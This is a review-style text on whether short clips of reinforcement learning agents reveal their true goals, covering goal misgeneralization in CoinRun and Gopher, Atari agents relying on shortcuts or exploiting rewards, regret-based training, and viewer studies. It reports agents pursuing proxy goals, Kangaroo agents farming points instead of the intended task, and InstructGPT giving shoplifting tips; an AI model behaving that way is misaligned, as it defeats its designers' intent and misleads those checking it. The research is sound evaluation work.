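One of Shah and colleagues' examples used an agent that another team had trained, without designing it to fail. Its task was to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from game to game and that it had to discover. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own rewards. It scored far worse than an agent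 moving at random. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and it hurt the agent's score much less.

Training clips of this agent would show it visiting the spheres in the right order, close behind its partner. A careful viewer could suspect that it was only following and check clips where the partner had left. But the agent also learned to remember the order after the partner disappeared, so those clips would look right too.

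A wrongly learned goal can show up in the same environment when the runs are longer. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, but this one kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games learned to distinguish between times with and without monsters. A reviewer should therefore ask how long the recorded runs were, because 50 short games may never reach a situation that arises in one long game.

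A model can also learn the wrong goal without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. For an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question first, a rule that fit all ten samples, just as "go right" fit all the CoinRun agent's training clips.

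They are less sure that InstructGPT learned the wrong goal. This OpenAI language model gave detailed tips on shoplifting although its training was meant to make it harmless. Perhaps it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers. In that case the model learned what it was rewarded for, and the reward was at fault.

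A reviewer is more likely to spot a faulty reward in ordinary clips. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and free her child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Anyone who knows the purpose of the game would notice this in a few clips of normal play, even though the agents scored fairly high.

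### Standard Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues also found a problem in unmodified Pong that ordinary clips would not reveal. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so their heights are more than 99% correlated. Agents can therefore play well by watching the opponent and largely ignoring the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agents dropped to the level of random play.

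They discovered this by building agents whose decisions they could read as a series of comparisons, one of which used the vertical distance between the two paddles. They also made importance maps for ordinary neural networks, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a decision. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent understood the game. A video summary would have been just as reassuring, since the agent's paddle was in the right place to return the ball.

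Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, although the label is debatable. An agent that plays at random level without its cue looks more like one that has lost a skill, and it may have been trying to return the ball all along. Either way, the reviewer can't tell from training clips which cue the agent uses when the two cues always agree.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested for this kind of weakness in 17 Atari games. They altered the games by changing values in memory, mostly to make them easier or to change something irrelevant such as a color. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. Each table entry gives the typical score in the original game and then in the altered one. DQN is a classic form of Q-learning with a neural network, and IMPALA is an actor-critic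 method.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

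In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. With the cars standing still, this is trivial for a person, but the DQN agent scored nothing. Given the Ms. Pac-Man results, someone who has watched one of these agents play well in one maze should not approve it for another.

To check that the altered games weren't just harder, Blüml and colleagues had more than 120 people each practice one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then play both the original and the altered version. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, though by less than any agent's. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep learning methods overall, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

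These numbers are closer to a measure of frequency than the CoinRun experiments, because nobody altered the games before training. But the alterations aren't a fair sample of possible changes. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 altered games for the comparison with people partly because most agents did worse on them. On their larger set of 32 alterations, itself selected from more than 200, the DQN agent's score fell in 27 and rose in five. In Star Gunner, a shooting game, its score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the enemy flyers stood still.

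A drop in the score also doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. The Kangaroo agent that scores zero without monkeys may have learned to punch monkeys and have nothing left to punch, which would fit the habit Delfosse and colleagues describe. Or the agent's network may respond unpredictably to a screen without monkeys. Blüml and colleagues treat the drops as signs that agents rely on shortcuts, features that happen to correlate with success in training. This is plausible, but they report scores and don't test whether the agents competently pursue some other goal. A few clips from the altered game would help, since a viewer can often tell whether a kangaroo is stuck or looking for something to hit.

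### How rare the revealing levels can be

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made a large difference. A reviewer might hope that realistic training environments usually have enough variety of this kind. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how much variety is needed and whether a different training objective could work with less.

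One approach treats an environment as a collection of levels and sorts them by whether they distinguish a proxy goal from the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible result for the intended goal by more than some amount C. A share α of the levels is distinguishing in training, and a larger share β is distinguishing in deployment.

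Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels and somewhere else in the other 1% (α = 1%). In use, it is always somewhere else (β = 100%). A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points in training, and a perfect mouse averages 1. Real training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy within ε = 0.02 of the best. It could then stop at the corner mouse, which may get almost no points in use.

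Their first theorem states this in general, for scores between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy is within ε of the best average score in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use, and falls short on the intended goal by more than βC. The theorem shows that ordinary training permits such a policy, but it doesn't show that training will find one. That depends on what the network learns most easily, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out.

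The alternative is to train for low regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best possible score in that level and the policy's own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected score, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In minimax expected regret, an adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and training looks for the policy with the lowest regret against this adversary. For the corner mouse, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. This raises the mouse's regret from 0.01 to nearly 1, so it no longer passes.

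By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the best under this objective is also within ε of the best score in use. If a policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy can be best in every level and so have zero regret whatever the adversary does. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε for every mix of levels, including the mix in use. The guarantee therefore holds only for levels that the adversary could have chosen. It also requires the reward to be correct in those rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that rewards may well be wrong in such corner cases.

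They tested both objectives in three maze games on a small grid. The cheese was usually in the corner in one game and on a dish in another. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from zero to 100%, with several values between 0.001% and 10%. They tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the agents in the corner and key games learned the proxy goal unless the share was at least about 10%. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents' scores for the proxy goal remained high, which indicates that they hadn't lost their skill. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a safe threshold for other environments.

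The regret-based methods stored levels where the agent's estimated regret was high and trained on them repeatedly. In most cases this raised the share of distinguishing levels well above what the generator supplied. In the corner game, agents trained with any of these methods learned the intended goal when the generator's share was 1%, and with some methods they learned it at smaller shares. Results were weaker in the key game, where one of the more advanced methods did worse than ordinary training. That method estimated a level's best possible score from the highest score the agent had achieved there, which is too low if the agent rarely opens all the chests by chance. When a program calculated the exact best score instead, the same method worked in all three games at every share tested above zero.

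When only a small share of levels are distinguishing, a reviewer who watches a few random games will probably miss the evidence. Choosing clips by importance may not help either, if the agent's value estimates respond as little to the cheese as the CoinRun critic's did to the coin. Regret would probably be a better score for finding such games, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues used it for training, not for summaries. A mouse that leaves the cheese behind has high regret whatever the agent's own estimates are, provided that someone can calculate the best possible score.

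If the share is zero, the store of high-regret levels has nothing to draw on. One method also makes small random changes to its levels, and the agent it trained still learned the intended goal, but only when these changes could move the cheese away from the corner.

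## Testing what viewers conclude from a summary

So far, the reviewer has worked out on paper what a summary entitles her to believe, but most people will just watch the clips and form an impression. Several research groups have tested such impressions by showing people summaries and then asking them questions about the agents.

### Choosing the better agent

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with 40 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned the rules of Pac-Man, passed a quiz, and then watched summaries of two agents side by side. They picked the agent they wanted to play on their behalf and earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Everyone made nine choices, comparing each pair of the agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games once with HIGHLIGHTS clips, once with random clips and once with the first clips of play.

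The odds of picking the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. These are ratios of odds, not of success rates. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, their odds would be 1.5 to 1. With HIGHLIGHTS clips, their odds would be 2.38 times as high, or 3.57 to 1, which is a success rate of 78%. On the scale that Amir and Amir use, the advantage over first clips is large and the advantage over random clips is small.

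HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir think that the agents trained for 200 and 400 games were too similar for any summary to help much, while the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 games were so different that random clips were enough.

In a second experiment, 48 new participants saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries in place of the first clips. This time both HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat random clips in all three pairings. Compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS only in the hardest pairing, probably because it included the clip of a ghost catching the weakest agent.

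Five well-chosen clips can therefore help people with no training in the field choose between two agents. But choosing the better agent takes less knowledge than predicting what either will do. One participant explained a choice by saying "He went the way I would have", reasoning that could lead to the right answer without any understanding of the policy. The agents also played in the maze they had trained in, and the correct answer was the agent with the higher average score there.

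### Deciding when to take control

A robot's supervisor has to decide in each situation whether to step in. Huang and colleagues tested this decision with their two highway policies, the worse of which fails in some simple traffic scenarios. They divided 60 people into three groups. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another watched each policy drive for a minute, and the third saw how the policies acted in random states. Everyone then rated how likely they were to take control from each policy in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

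People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). In the other two groups, this difference was not significant. The critical-states group also tended to say they trusted the better policy more, but not significantly so.

People who had seen the critical states were also more willing than the other groups to leave either policy in control in the seven critical situations. The worse policy fails in at least two of those situations, so some of the added trust may have been misplaced.

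People can also be too cautious. In Huang and colleagues' Pong experiment, some participants saw a complete set of critical states in which the policy always acted correctly. Almost half of them still said they would take control in a critical state that resembled one they had just seen the policy handle.

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* tested whether a summary can teach people where an agent is weak. The agent drives well in three of four highway lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerates or only brakes. For each summary of five episodes, a program learned to imitate the agent from those episodes alone. The summary's score was how well the program then predicted the agent's actions in other recorded episodes. Of 160 participants, some saw a high-scoring summary and others a low-scoring one. They were then shown pairs of paused scenes and chose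 the one in which they would take over. Those with the high-scoring summary chose better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognize that the left lane was the problem.

This shows that viewers can learn about a weak region from examples if the agent visits that region in the recordings. But the comparison summary was chosen for its low score, so a reviewer can't tell from this result how much she would gain over random clips.

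In a pilot for the same study, people saw a summary and had to pick out the same agent from several with different policies. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to pick an agent that collided, regardless of its speed or how often it changed lanes. The collision clip seems to have outweighed the others, so a reviewer who sees a crash should also look carefully at the other clips, because the agent may have other faults.

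### Judging strengths and priorities

In the experiments of *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, people had to say what an agent was good and bad at. The game was Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road full of cars, a strip of grass, and a river where it has to jump from log to log to reach lily pads. There were three agents:

- a well-tuned agent, which reached the highest levels;
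- a far-sighted agent, which saw cars from so far away that it became too cautious and often ran out of moves;
- a water-fearing agent, whose penalty for dying in the river was twice the reward for a lily pad. It never drowned in 2,000 test games, but it never reached a lily pad either.

The researchers compared 11 kinds of summary, most of them made of four clips of about five seconds. They excluded five careless participants, leaving 77. Participants believed they were watching human players. Among other things, the researchers asked them which parts of the screen each player normally spent time in. The table shows how far the answers were from the truth, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible difference.

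| Summary | Well-tuned | Far-sighted | Water-fearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best moments | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Only the worst moments | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Clips of the best moments gave people an accurate idea of the well-tuned agent and a wrong idea of the other two. Clips of the worst moments gave an accurate idea only of the water-fearing agent. The mixed summary wasn't the best of the three for the well-tuned or water-fearing agent, but it was never far behind. Since a reviewer doesn't know in advance what kind of agent she has, a mixture is safer.

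The researchers also asked viewers where each agent needed more practice. None of the 11 summaries led to good answers about the water-fearing agent, and the difference from the truth was always at least 0.44. Part of the reason may be that the researchers defined the truth as the number of deaths in each region. The agent avoided the river and so never died there, which means a viewer who noticed that it couldn't cross the river would have been marked wrong. Researchers who test viewers' judgment also have to decide what the agent's weakness is, and a count of failures doesn't always show it.

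Other experiments asked people to infer an agent's priorities. The designers gave each agent a different reward, so they had some idea of the right answer. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, one simulated car received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. Some saw HIGHLIGHTS clips and some saw clips drawn at random. Others saw still pictures of the chosen states with bar charts showing how much the agent expected to gain from each kind of reward.

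In Pac-Man (159 participants), the HIGHLIGHTS clips gave people a significantly better idea of the agents' priorities than random clips did, but on the highway (127 participants) they did not. Even in Pac-Man, only 30% of HIGHLIGHTS viewers noticed that one agent valued eating ghosts slightly more than eating regular pellets, compared with 12% of random-clip viewers. For the car that preferred speeding up to changing lanes, 26% of HIGHLIGHTS viewers and 18% of random-clip viewers were right, both below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. With the bar charts, the figures rose to 55% for HIGHLIGHTS states and 44% for random ones. These charts require a network trained to estimate each reward separately, so they are not available for most agents.

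The Pac-Man agents in this study also show why the reward is not a reliable guide to an agent's priorities. With no special weighting of the rewards, the agent concentrated on regular pellets because the maze contains so many of them, although each is worth the least. The researchers had to watch each agent's actions and Q-values for several full games to identify its priorities, while viewers had to infer them from five clips.

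Huber, Weitz and André (2021) added saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that influenced a decision, to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries of Pac-Man agents. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reports that people understood the agents' strategies no better with the maps than with the same states alone, and that participants earned 37% of the possible points.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues tried another addition, counterfactual pictures, which are slightly altered versions of a game state in which the agent would choose a different action. For example, if Pac-Man takes a detour to a power pellet but would go straight there with a ghost removed from the picture, he was probably avoiding the ghost. An image generator made the pictures, and only 46% to 59% of those for the Pac-Man agents changed the agent's action as intended.

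The researchers trained three agents, one mainly to eat blue ghosts, one mainly to eat power pellets and one mainly to avoid ghosts. For each agent, participants saw five states that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had chosen, with the agent's action in each. They then picked the object they thought mattered most to the agent, choosing up to two from a list of six. They received a point only if they picked the right object and no wrong one, though picking Pac-Man never counted as wrong.

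The 30 people who saw only the chosen states scored 0.8 out of 3 on average. Guessing at random among the five other objects would average 0.6. The 23 people with the new counterfactual pictures averaged 1.65, and the 28 with pictures from an older generator averaged 1.18.

States chosen by a standard selection rule gave most people little idea of these agents' goals, even though the goals affected what the agents did in the ordinary game and so should have been relatively easy to recognize. This may be partly because participants saw still pictures, which provide less context than clips.

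Participants also had to choose which of two agents would earn more points and which would survive longer. Neither set of pictures improved these choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that people need to know which strategy works as well as which one an agent uses. People often assume that a Pac-Man who survives longer will score more, but one who takes risks to eat blue ghosts can earn far more.

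### Confidence and accuracy

Amir and Amir's experiments give a reviewer little reason to treat her confidence about an agent as a sign that she has seen enough. Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7. When comparing the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips but were no more confident. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS viewers again chose better than random-clip viewers, and their confidence again did not differ.

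People's confidence gave some indication of their accuracy. They tended to be less confident with the first clips of play, which were also the worst guide. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised both confidence and accuracy in the hardest comparison, but in the easiest one it raised confidence over plain HIGHLIGHTS without a significant gain in accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that people overestimate what they know because they see only a short summary and are unaware of what it leaves out.

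Viewers' satisfaction is also a poor guide to how well they understand an agent. In the *GANterfactual-RL* experiment, people who saw only the chosen states rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, while people who also saw the older counterfactual pictures rated theirs at 3.20, although the second group understood the agents somewhat better. In the study with bar charts, the charts made people's answers more accurate but hardly changed their confidence or satisfaction.

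A reviewer can test how well she understands an agent after watching a summary of its behavior. A colleague can show her ten new recordings of the agent, pause each one at a decision, and have her write down what she expects the agent to do next. If there are three plausible actions each time, guessing would give her about three correct answers. This tests her only on the kinds of situation in the recordings, so her colleague should include recordings from the place where the agent will work.

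### Starting the agent in unfamiliar states

In all these experiments, the questions were about the environment that the clips came from. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tested what viewers can predict after a distribution shift and proposed a new way of making clips for this purpose.

Suppose a building has four connected rooms and the agent always starts in the top-left one during training. A well-trained agent will take nearly the same route to its destination every time and may never enter the top-right room. A programmer could place the agent in random states, but in most environments many of these could never occur, such as a car embedded in a wall. Frost and colleagues instead use a second program, the exploratory policy, to take the agent somewhere unusual by legal moves:

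1. The trained agent runs in its training environment, and the program pauses it at a random moment.
2. The exploratory policy takes over for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent to a state that it would rarely or never reach on its own.
3. The trained agent takes over again and continues until the end of the episode.
4. The viewer watches a video of step 3.

Frost and colleagues call the state at the start of step 3 a counterfactual state, since the clip answers the question of what the agent would do if it were there. (The counterfactual pictures of Pac-Man are different, because an image generator draws them.)

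The method works best if the agent's policy and the rules of the environment stay the same and only the starting state changes. From the same starting state, any sequence of events is then as likely in the clips as in use. If each starting state is also as common in the clips as in use, the clips are a fair sample of the agent's behavior in use. Nobody knows in advance where the agent will start, so Frost and colleagues aim to make all reachable states equally likely.

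This gives a finite value for W, the factor by which an episode can be likelier in use than in testing. If the clips start at random places across four equally large rooms, but in use the agent will start at random places in only one of them, each of those places is four times as likely in use as in the clips, so W = 4. With 300 randomly chosen clips and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is 4 × 1% = 4%. But a summary usually has about ten clips. If none of them shows a failure, the bound is 4 × 26%, which is more than 100% and so doesn't rule out any failure rate. The calculation also assumes that the agent has no memory of how it reached the starting state.

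Frost and colleagues discuss five kinds of difference between training and use.

| Difference in use | Are the new clips informative? |
|---|---|
| A. The agent starts in a state that it could have reached in training | Yes |
| B. The agent starts in a state that it could not have reached in training | Probably not |
| C. A piece of wall is missing, but the agent's network represents the scene in almost the same way | Yes, because the agent acts as if the wall were still there |
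| D. The rules of movement change everywhere | Probably not |
| E. The rules of movement change in a few places | In part: the clips can't predict the change, but they can show what the agent does once it ends up in an unfamiliar state |

Their experiment covers only A. They expect the method to work for C and E too, but a reviewer would need a way to know that the network represents the changed scene in the same way.

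The CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, falls under B. An exploratory policy can move the agent to any reachable part of a training level, but it can't move the coin away from the right end. The same is true in the corridor example. The method has a better chance with the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, because an exploratory policy with enough steps could destroy all the monsters.

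### What viewers predicted in the four-room experiment

For the experiment, Frost and colleagues built a small grid world with four rooms connected by doors. They trained an agent there until it performed well from its usual starting room. The world was simple enough that they wrote the exploratory policy by hand. This policy picked a reachable state at random and moved the agent there. The participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with high approval ratings.

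Each participant saw ten clips of the agent. One group saw random clips from the agent's usual starting room. Another saw the agent's ten most critical states, those in which its policy had the lowest entropy, also recorded from the usual room. A third saw random clips that began in counterfactual states. Participants then answered ten questions on one of two tasks.

In the first task, participants saw the agent in a room where it had not started during training and where it usually failed. They watched three videos of what might happen next and picked the one they thought showed this agent. One video did show the agent, another showed a policy that always succeeded in that room, and the third showed a policy that failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, participants saw a starting position and predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

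| Clips | Picked the real video (guessing: 33%) | Correctly predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical states | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Counterfactual states | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

People who had seen random clips picked the real video in only about one of every 25 questions, far less often than if they had guessed at random. Frost and colleagues don't report which wrong video people chose, but it was probably the one in which the agent succeeded. The clips had shown the agent reaching its goal from its usual room, and viewers probably expected it to do the same in the new one. Clips of critical states helped only a little, since they all began in the usual room too.

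Frost and colleagues' result shows how readily people who have seen an agent do well assume it will also do well in a place they haven't seen. The clips gave them no way to tell whether that assumption was justified. The 4% accuracy is not a general rate for people who generalize from clips, because the test used a room where the agent fails, and anyone who expected it to succeed was bound to be wrong on nearly every question. If the agent had handled all four rooms well, the same expectation would have produced nearly perfect scores.

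Each group had only ten people. Each person answered ten questions, but those answers aren't independent, because someone who expects the agent to succeed everywhere will get all ten wrong for the same reason. The difference between the counterfactual clips and the other two kinds was still statistically significant. Bad luck is also unlikely to explain the 4% accuracy, since people who guessed would average more than three right answers out of ten. But the results come from one simple environment and one way of failing, and another team should repeat the experiment with more people before anyone relies on the exact figures.

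The 36% is a significant improvement on the other summaries but no real improvement on guessing, even though these viewers had much better clips. If the four rooms were equally large, an average of 2.5 of their ten clips began in the room they were asked about, and the chance that none did was only 6%. Yet they didn't reliably recognize how the agent behaved there. Frost and colleagues conclude that the new clips at least did not mislead people. Adding the right examples may therefore not be enough if viewers don't notice which ones matter. A label such as "this clip starts in a room that the agent never visited in training" might help.

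The paper gives the location of the first task's test room as the bottom right in one sentence, but as the top right in the next sentence and in a figure. This is probably a slip, and it matters little for the counterfactual clips because they covered all four rooms, but it makes the experiment harder to repeat exactly.

In the second task, participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from starting positions in all four rooms. Frost and colleagues used two agents, one that succeeded only from the top-left room and one that succeeded only from the bottom-right room. The three groups did not differ significantly. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, each agent would fail in three out of four cases, so someone who always answered "it will fail" would be right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups. Viewers in every group seem to have expected too much success,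 though the published totals combine the two agents and don't show where the errors were.

Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants brought assumptions to the task. Some thought that an agent always does the same thing in the same state, or that an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. The researchers describe this observation as anecdotal. It fits the 4% in the first task and the benefit of the doubt that people apparently gave the Pong policy.

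One objection is that Mechanical Turk workers aren't the people who approve agents. They had little experience with reinforcement learning and little time, and Frost and colleagues suggest that developers might do better. A developer would probably know that an agent can fail in a room it wasn't trained in and would ask where the clips were recorded. She might also learn more from the counterfactual clips. With random clips from the usual room, however, she still couldn't tell which of the three videos was real. At best she would recognize that she didn't know, and the questionnaire didn't offer that answer.

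### Viewers and agents with the wrong goal

None of the experiments described here used an agent known to have learned a proxy goal, like the one in CoinRun. Amir and Amir compared agents with more and less training, as did Huang and colleagues. The left-lane driver had a flaw that its designers built in. The Pac-Man and highway agents had unusual priorities that were visible in ordinary play, at least to someone who watched for long enough. Frost and colleagues' agent failed after a shift, but they didn't examine whether it was competently heading for the wrong place or was lost.

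A direct test could use two CoinRun agents, one trained with the coin always at the end of the level and the other with the coin in random places. Participants would see a summary of one agent, recorded in levels with the coin at the end. They would then see a new level with the coin in the middle and predict whether the agent would collect the coin or run past it.

The summaries of the two agents would look nearly the same, so viewers would give nearly the same answers about both. If each agent appeared equally often, about half the answers would be wrong, however carefully people watched. The experimenters could learn more by adding "I can't tell from these clips" as an answer and counting how many people chose it. They could also tell some participants that the coin had never moved in training, and see whether more of them then chose that answer.

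## Adding examples from outside the training distribution

Participants in such a test could do much better with clips from levels where the coin had moved, and these clips would be easy to provide. Policy summaries don't have to use recordings from training. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, needs recordings and Q-values, and it works the same way whether the recordings come from the training environment or an altered one. Deciding what to alter is hard, because a game or a road can change in more ways than anyone has time to test.

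### Changing the start or the layout

The most direct approach is to edit the environment by hand. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments, earns points the first time it crosses each segment, and loses when it touches one of five enemies.

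"Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes three kinds of state. On-policy states are the ones the agent encounters when it follows its own policy from the usual start. Off-policy states are ones that some other policy could reach in the same game but this one doesn't. Unreachable states are valid positions that no policy can reach from the usual start, such as a board with one segment already filled in when the game begins.

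An experimenter can produce off-policy states without changing the game. Witty and colleagues let the agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then forced 10 or 20 random moves, or they started the agent in a position from the middle of a person's game or another agent's game. Frost and colleagues' exploratory policy serves the same purpose. Unreachable states require a simulator whose contents someone can edit, so Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of Amidar. Before a game began, they made one of five changes:

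- removing one to four enemies;
- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path;
- adding a line segment;
- filling in one to four segments;
- starting the player in a random place.

In one example, filling in one segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. Filled segments and random starting positions hurt the agent's performance most overall. The agent mostly stood still and often lost without crossing any segments.

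These altered games might have been harder, so Witty and colleagues also trained new agents on each one. The new agents earned 77% of the normal reward with filled segments and 90% with random starts, which means the original agent's collapse was mostly due to the agent rather than to harder games. When enemies were missing, however, even an agent trained on that version earned only 14% of the normal reward, so a low score there doesn't reveal much about the original agent.

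Witty and colleagues recommend choosing alterations based on what will probably vary where the agent will be used, and running controlled experiments that change one component at a time. After 20 random moves, the player, the enemies and the filled segments may all be in unusual places, so it is unclear which of them caused a failure.

They also compared the agent's estimates of its future reward with the reward it earned. In ordinary games the errors were small, and the estimates were too high about as often as too low, but in off-policy and unreachable states they were consistently too high. Ranking clips from altered runs by this error would probably work better than ranking them by importance. The invented car that doesn't recognize a pedestrian has an estimated reward of 10 and gets −90, so its collision would rank near the top, although its importance is only 0.1. A CoinRun agent that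 runs past the coin toward a wall to which it assigns a high value would also rank high, because it never gets the reward it estimated. Bad luck can produce large errors too, so the reviewer still has to judge each clip.

Such a test can only reveal failures that the chosen alterations trigger, and its results apply only to the agent tested. When Witty and colleagues trained an agent with 50 random moves at the start of every game, its reward in the altered games almost doubled. A retrained agent therefore needs to be tested again, even if its ordinary play looks the same.

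### Generating states that meet a criterion

Instead of choosing alterations by hand, a program can search for interesting states. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such a search for Atari games and a driving simulator:

1. They recorded 10,000 frames of the trained agent's play, with some random moves mixed in.
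2. They trained a second network, the generator, to compress each frame into 100 numbers and redraw it from them. The training penalized errors most in the parts of the screen that influenced the agent's decision, and it also penalized redrawn frames that changed the agent's output.
3. They picked a criterion and had a program adjust the 100 numbers until the redrawn frame scored well on it. A penalty kept the numbers close to those of real frames.
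4. They looked at the resulting frames and ran the agent to check any suspicion.

One criterion is the gap between a state's highest and lowest Q-values, which HIGHLIGHTS also uses as its importance score. HIGHLIGHTS can only choose among recorded states, whereas the generator can also produce states that the agent never visited. Other criteria select states where even the best action has a low value, or where one particular action has a high value.

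In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states in which the agent assigned a high value to a particular action, many of the frames showed very little oxygen, whichever action they picked. The only sensible action when oxygen is low is to go up, so they suspected that the agent hadn't learned to account for oxygen. They ran it several times and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not collisions. They acknowledge that the flaw could have been found in the 10,000 recorded frames, but looking at a handful of pictures was much quicker.

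Rupprecht and colleagues' driving experiment resembles the invented pedestrian example. They trained a car in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. Then they generated states for which the car predicted a low future reward. These showed other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but never a car about to hit a person. The researchers concluded that the car didn't recognize the danger to pedestrians. To confirm this, they tested it in a second simulator, where people crossed while looking at their phones, and it ran them over.

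The generated frames alone would have been weak evidence, because the generator had learned from frames in which people crossed safely and may have been unable to draw a person right in front of the car. The frames helped the researchers decide where to look, but the proof came from an altered environment that someone had to design and build.

The frames may also show situations that can't happen. Rupprecht and colleagues measured how new their driving frames were and found that 73% differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of the pixels, but an impossible arrangement of cars would also count as new. The agent may also react differently to a redrawn frame than to a real one. When agents played whole games from redrawn frames, the Pong agent kept its average score of 14, while the Q*bert agent's score fell from 64 to 31.

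A reviewer, however, should ask whether a state could occur where the agent will work, rather than whether it was reachable in training. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle was unreachable in training but could easily occur in use. She can't tell from a picture of a state whether it could occur there.

### Small changes that alter the action

The altered Pac-Man pictures in Huber and colleagues' study are counterfactual explanations, which aim to show the smallest change that would lead to a different decision. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a person who is refused a loan and wants to know what to change in the application to get it accepted. For a policy, the changed states show roughly where the agent switches from one action to another.

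To make the pictures, Huber and colleagues sorted recorded states by the action the agent took in them, then trained a generator network to redraw a state from one group to look like a state from another. The redrawn state had to look like a real frame and lead the agent to choose the other group's action. The network also had to be able to turn it back into the original, which discouraged unnecessary edits.

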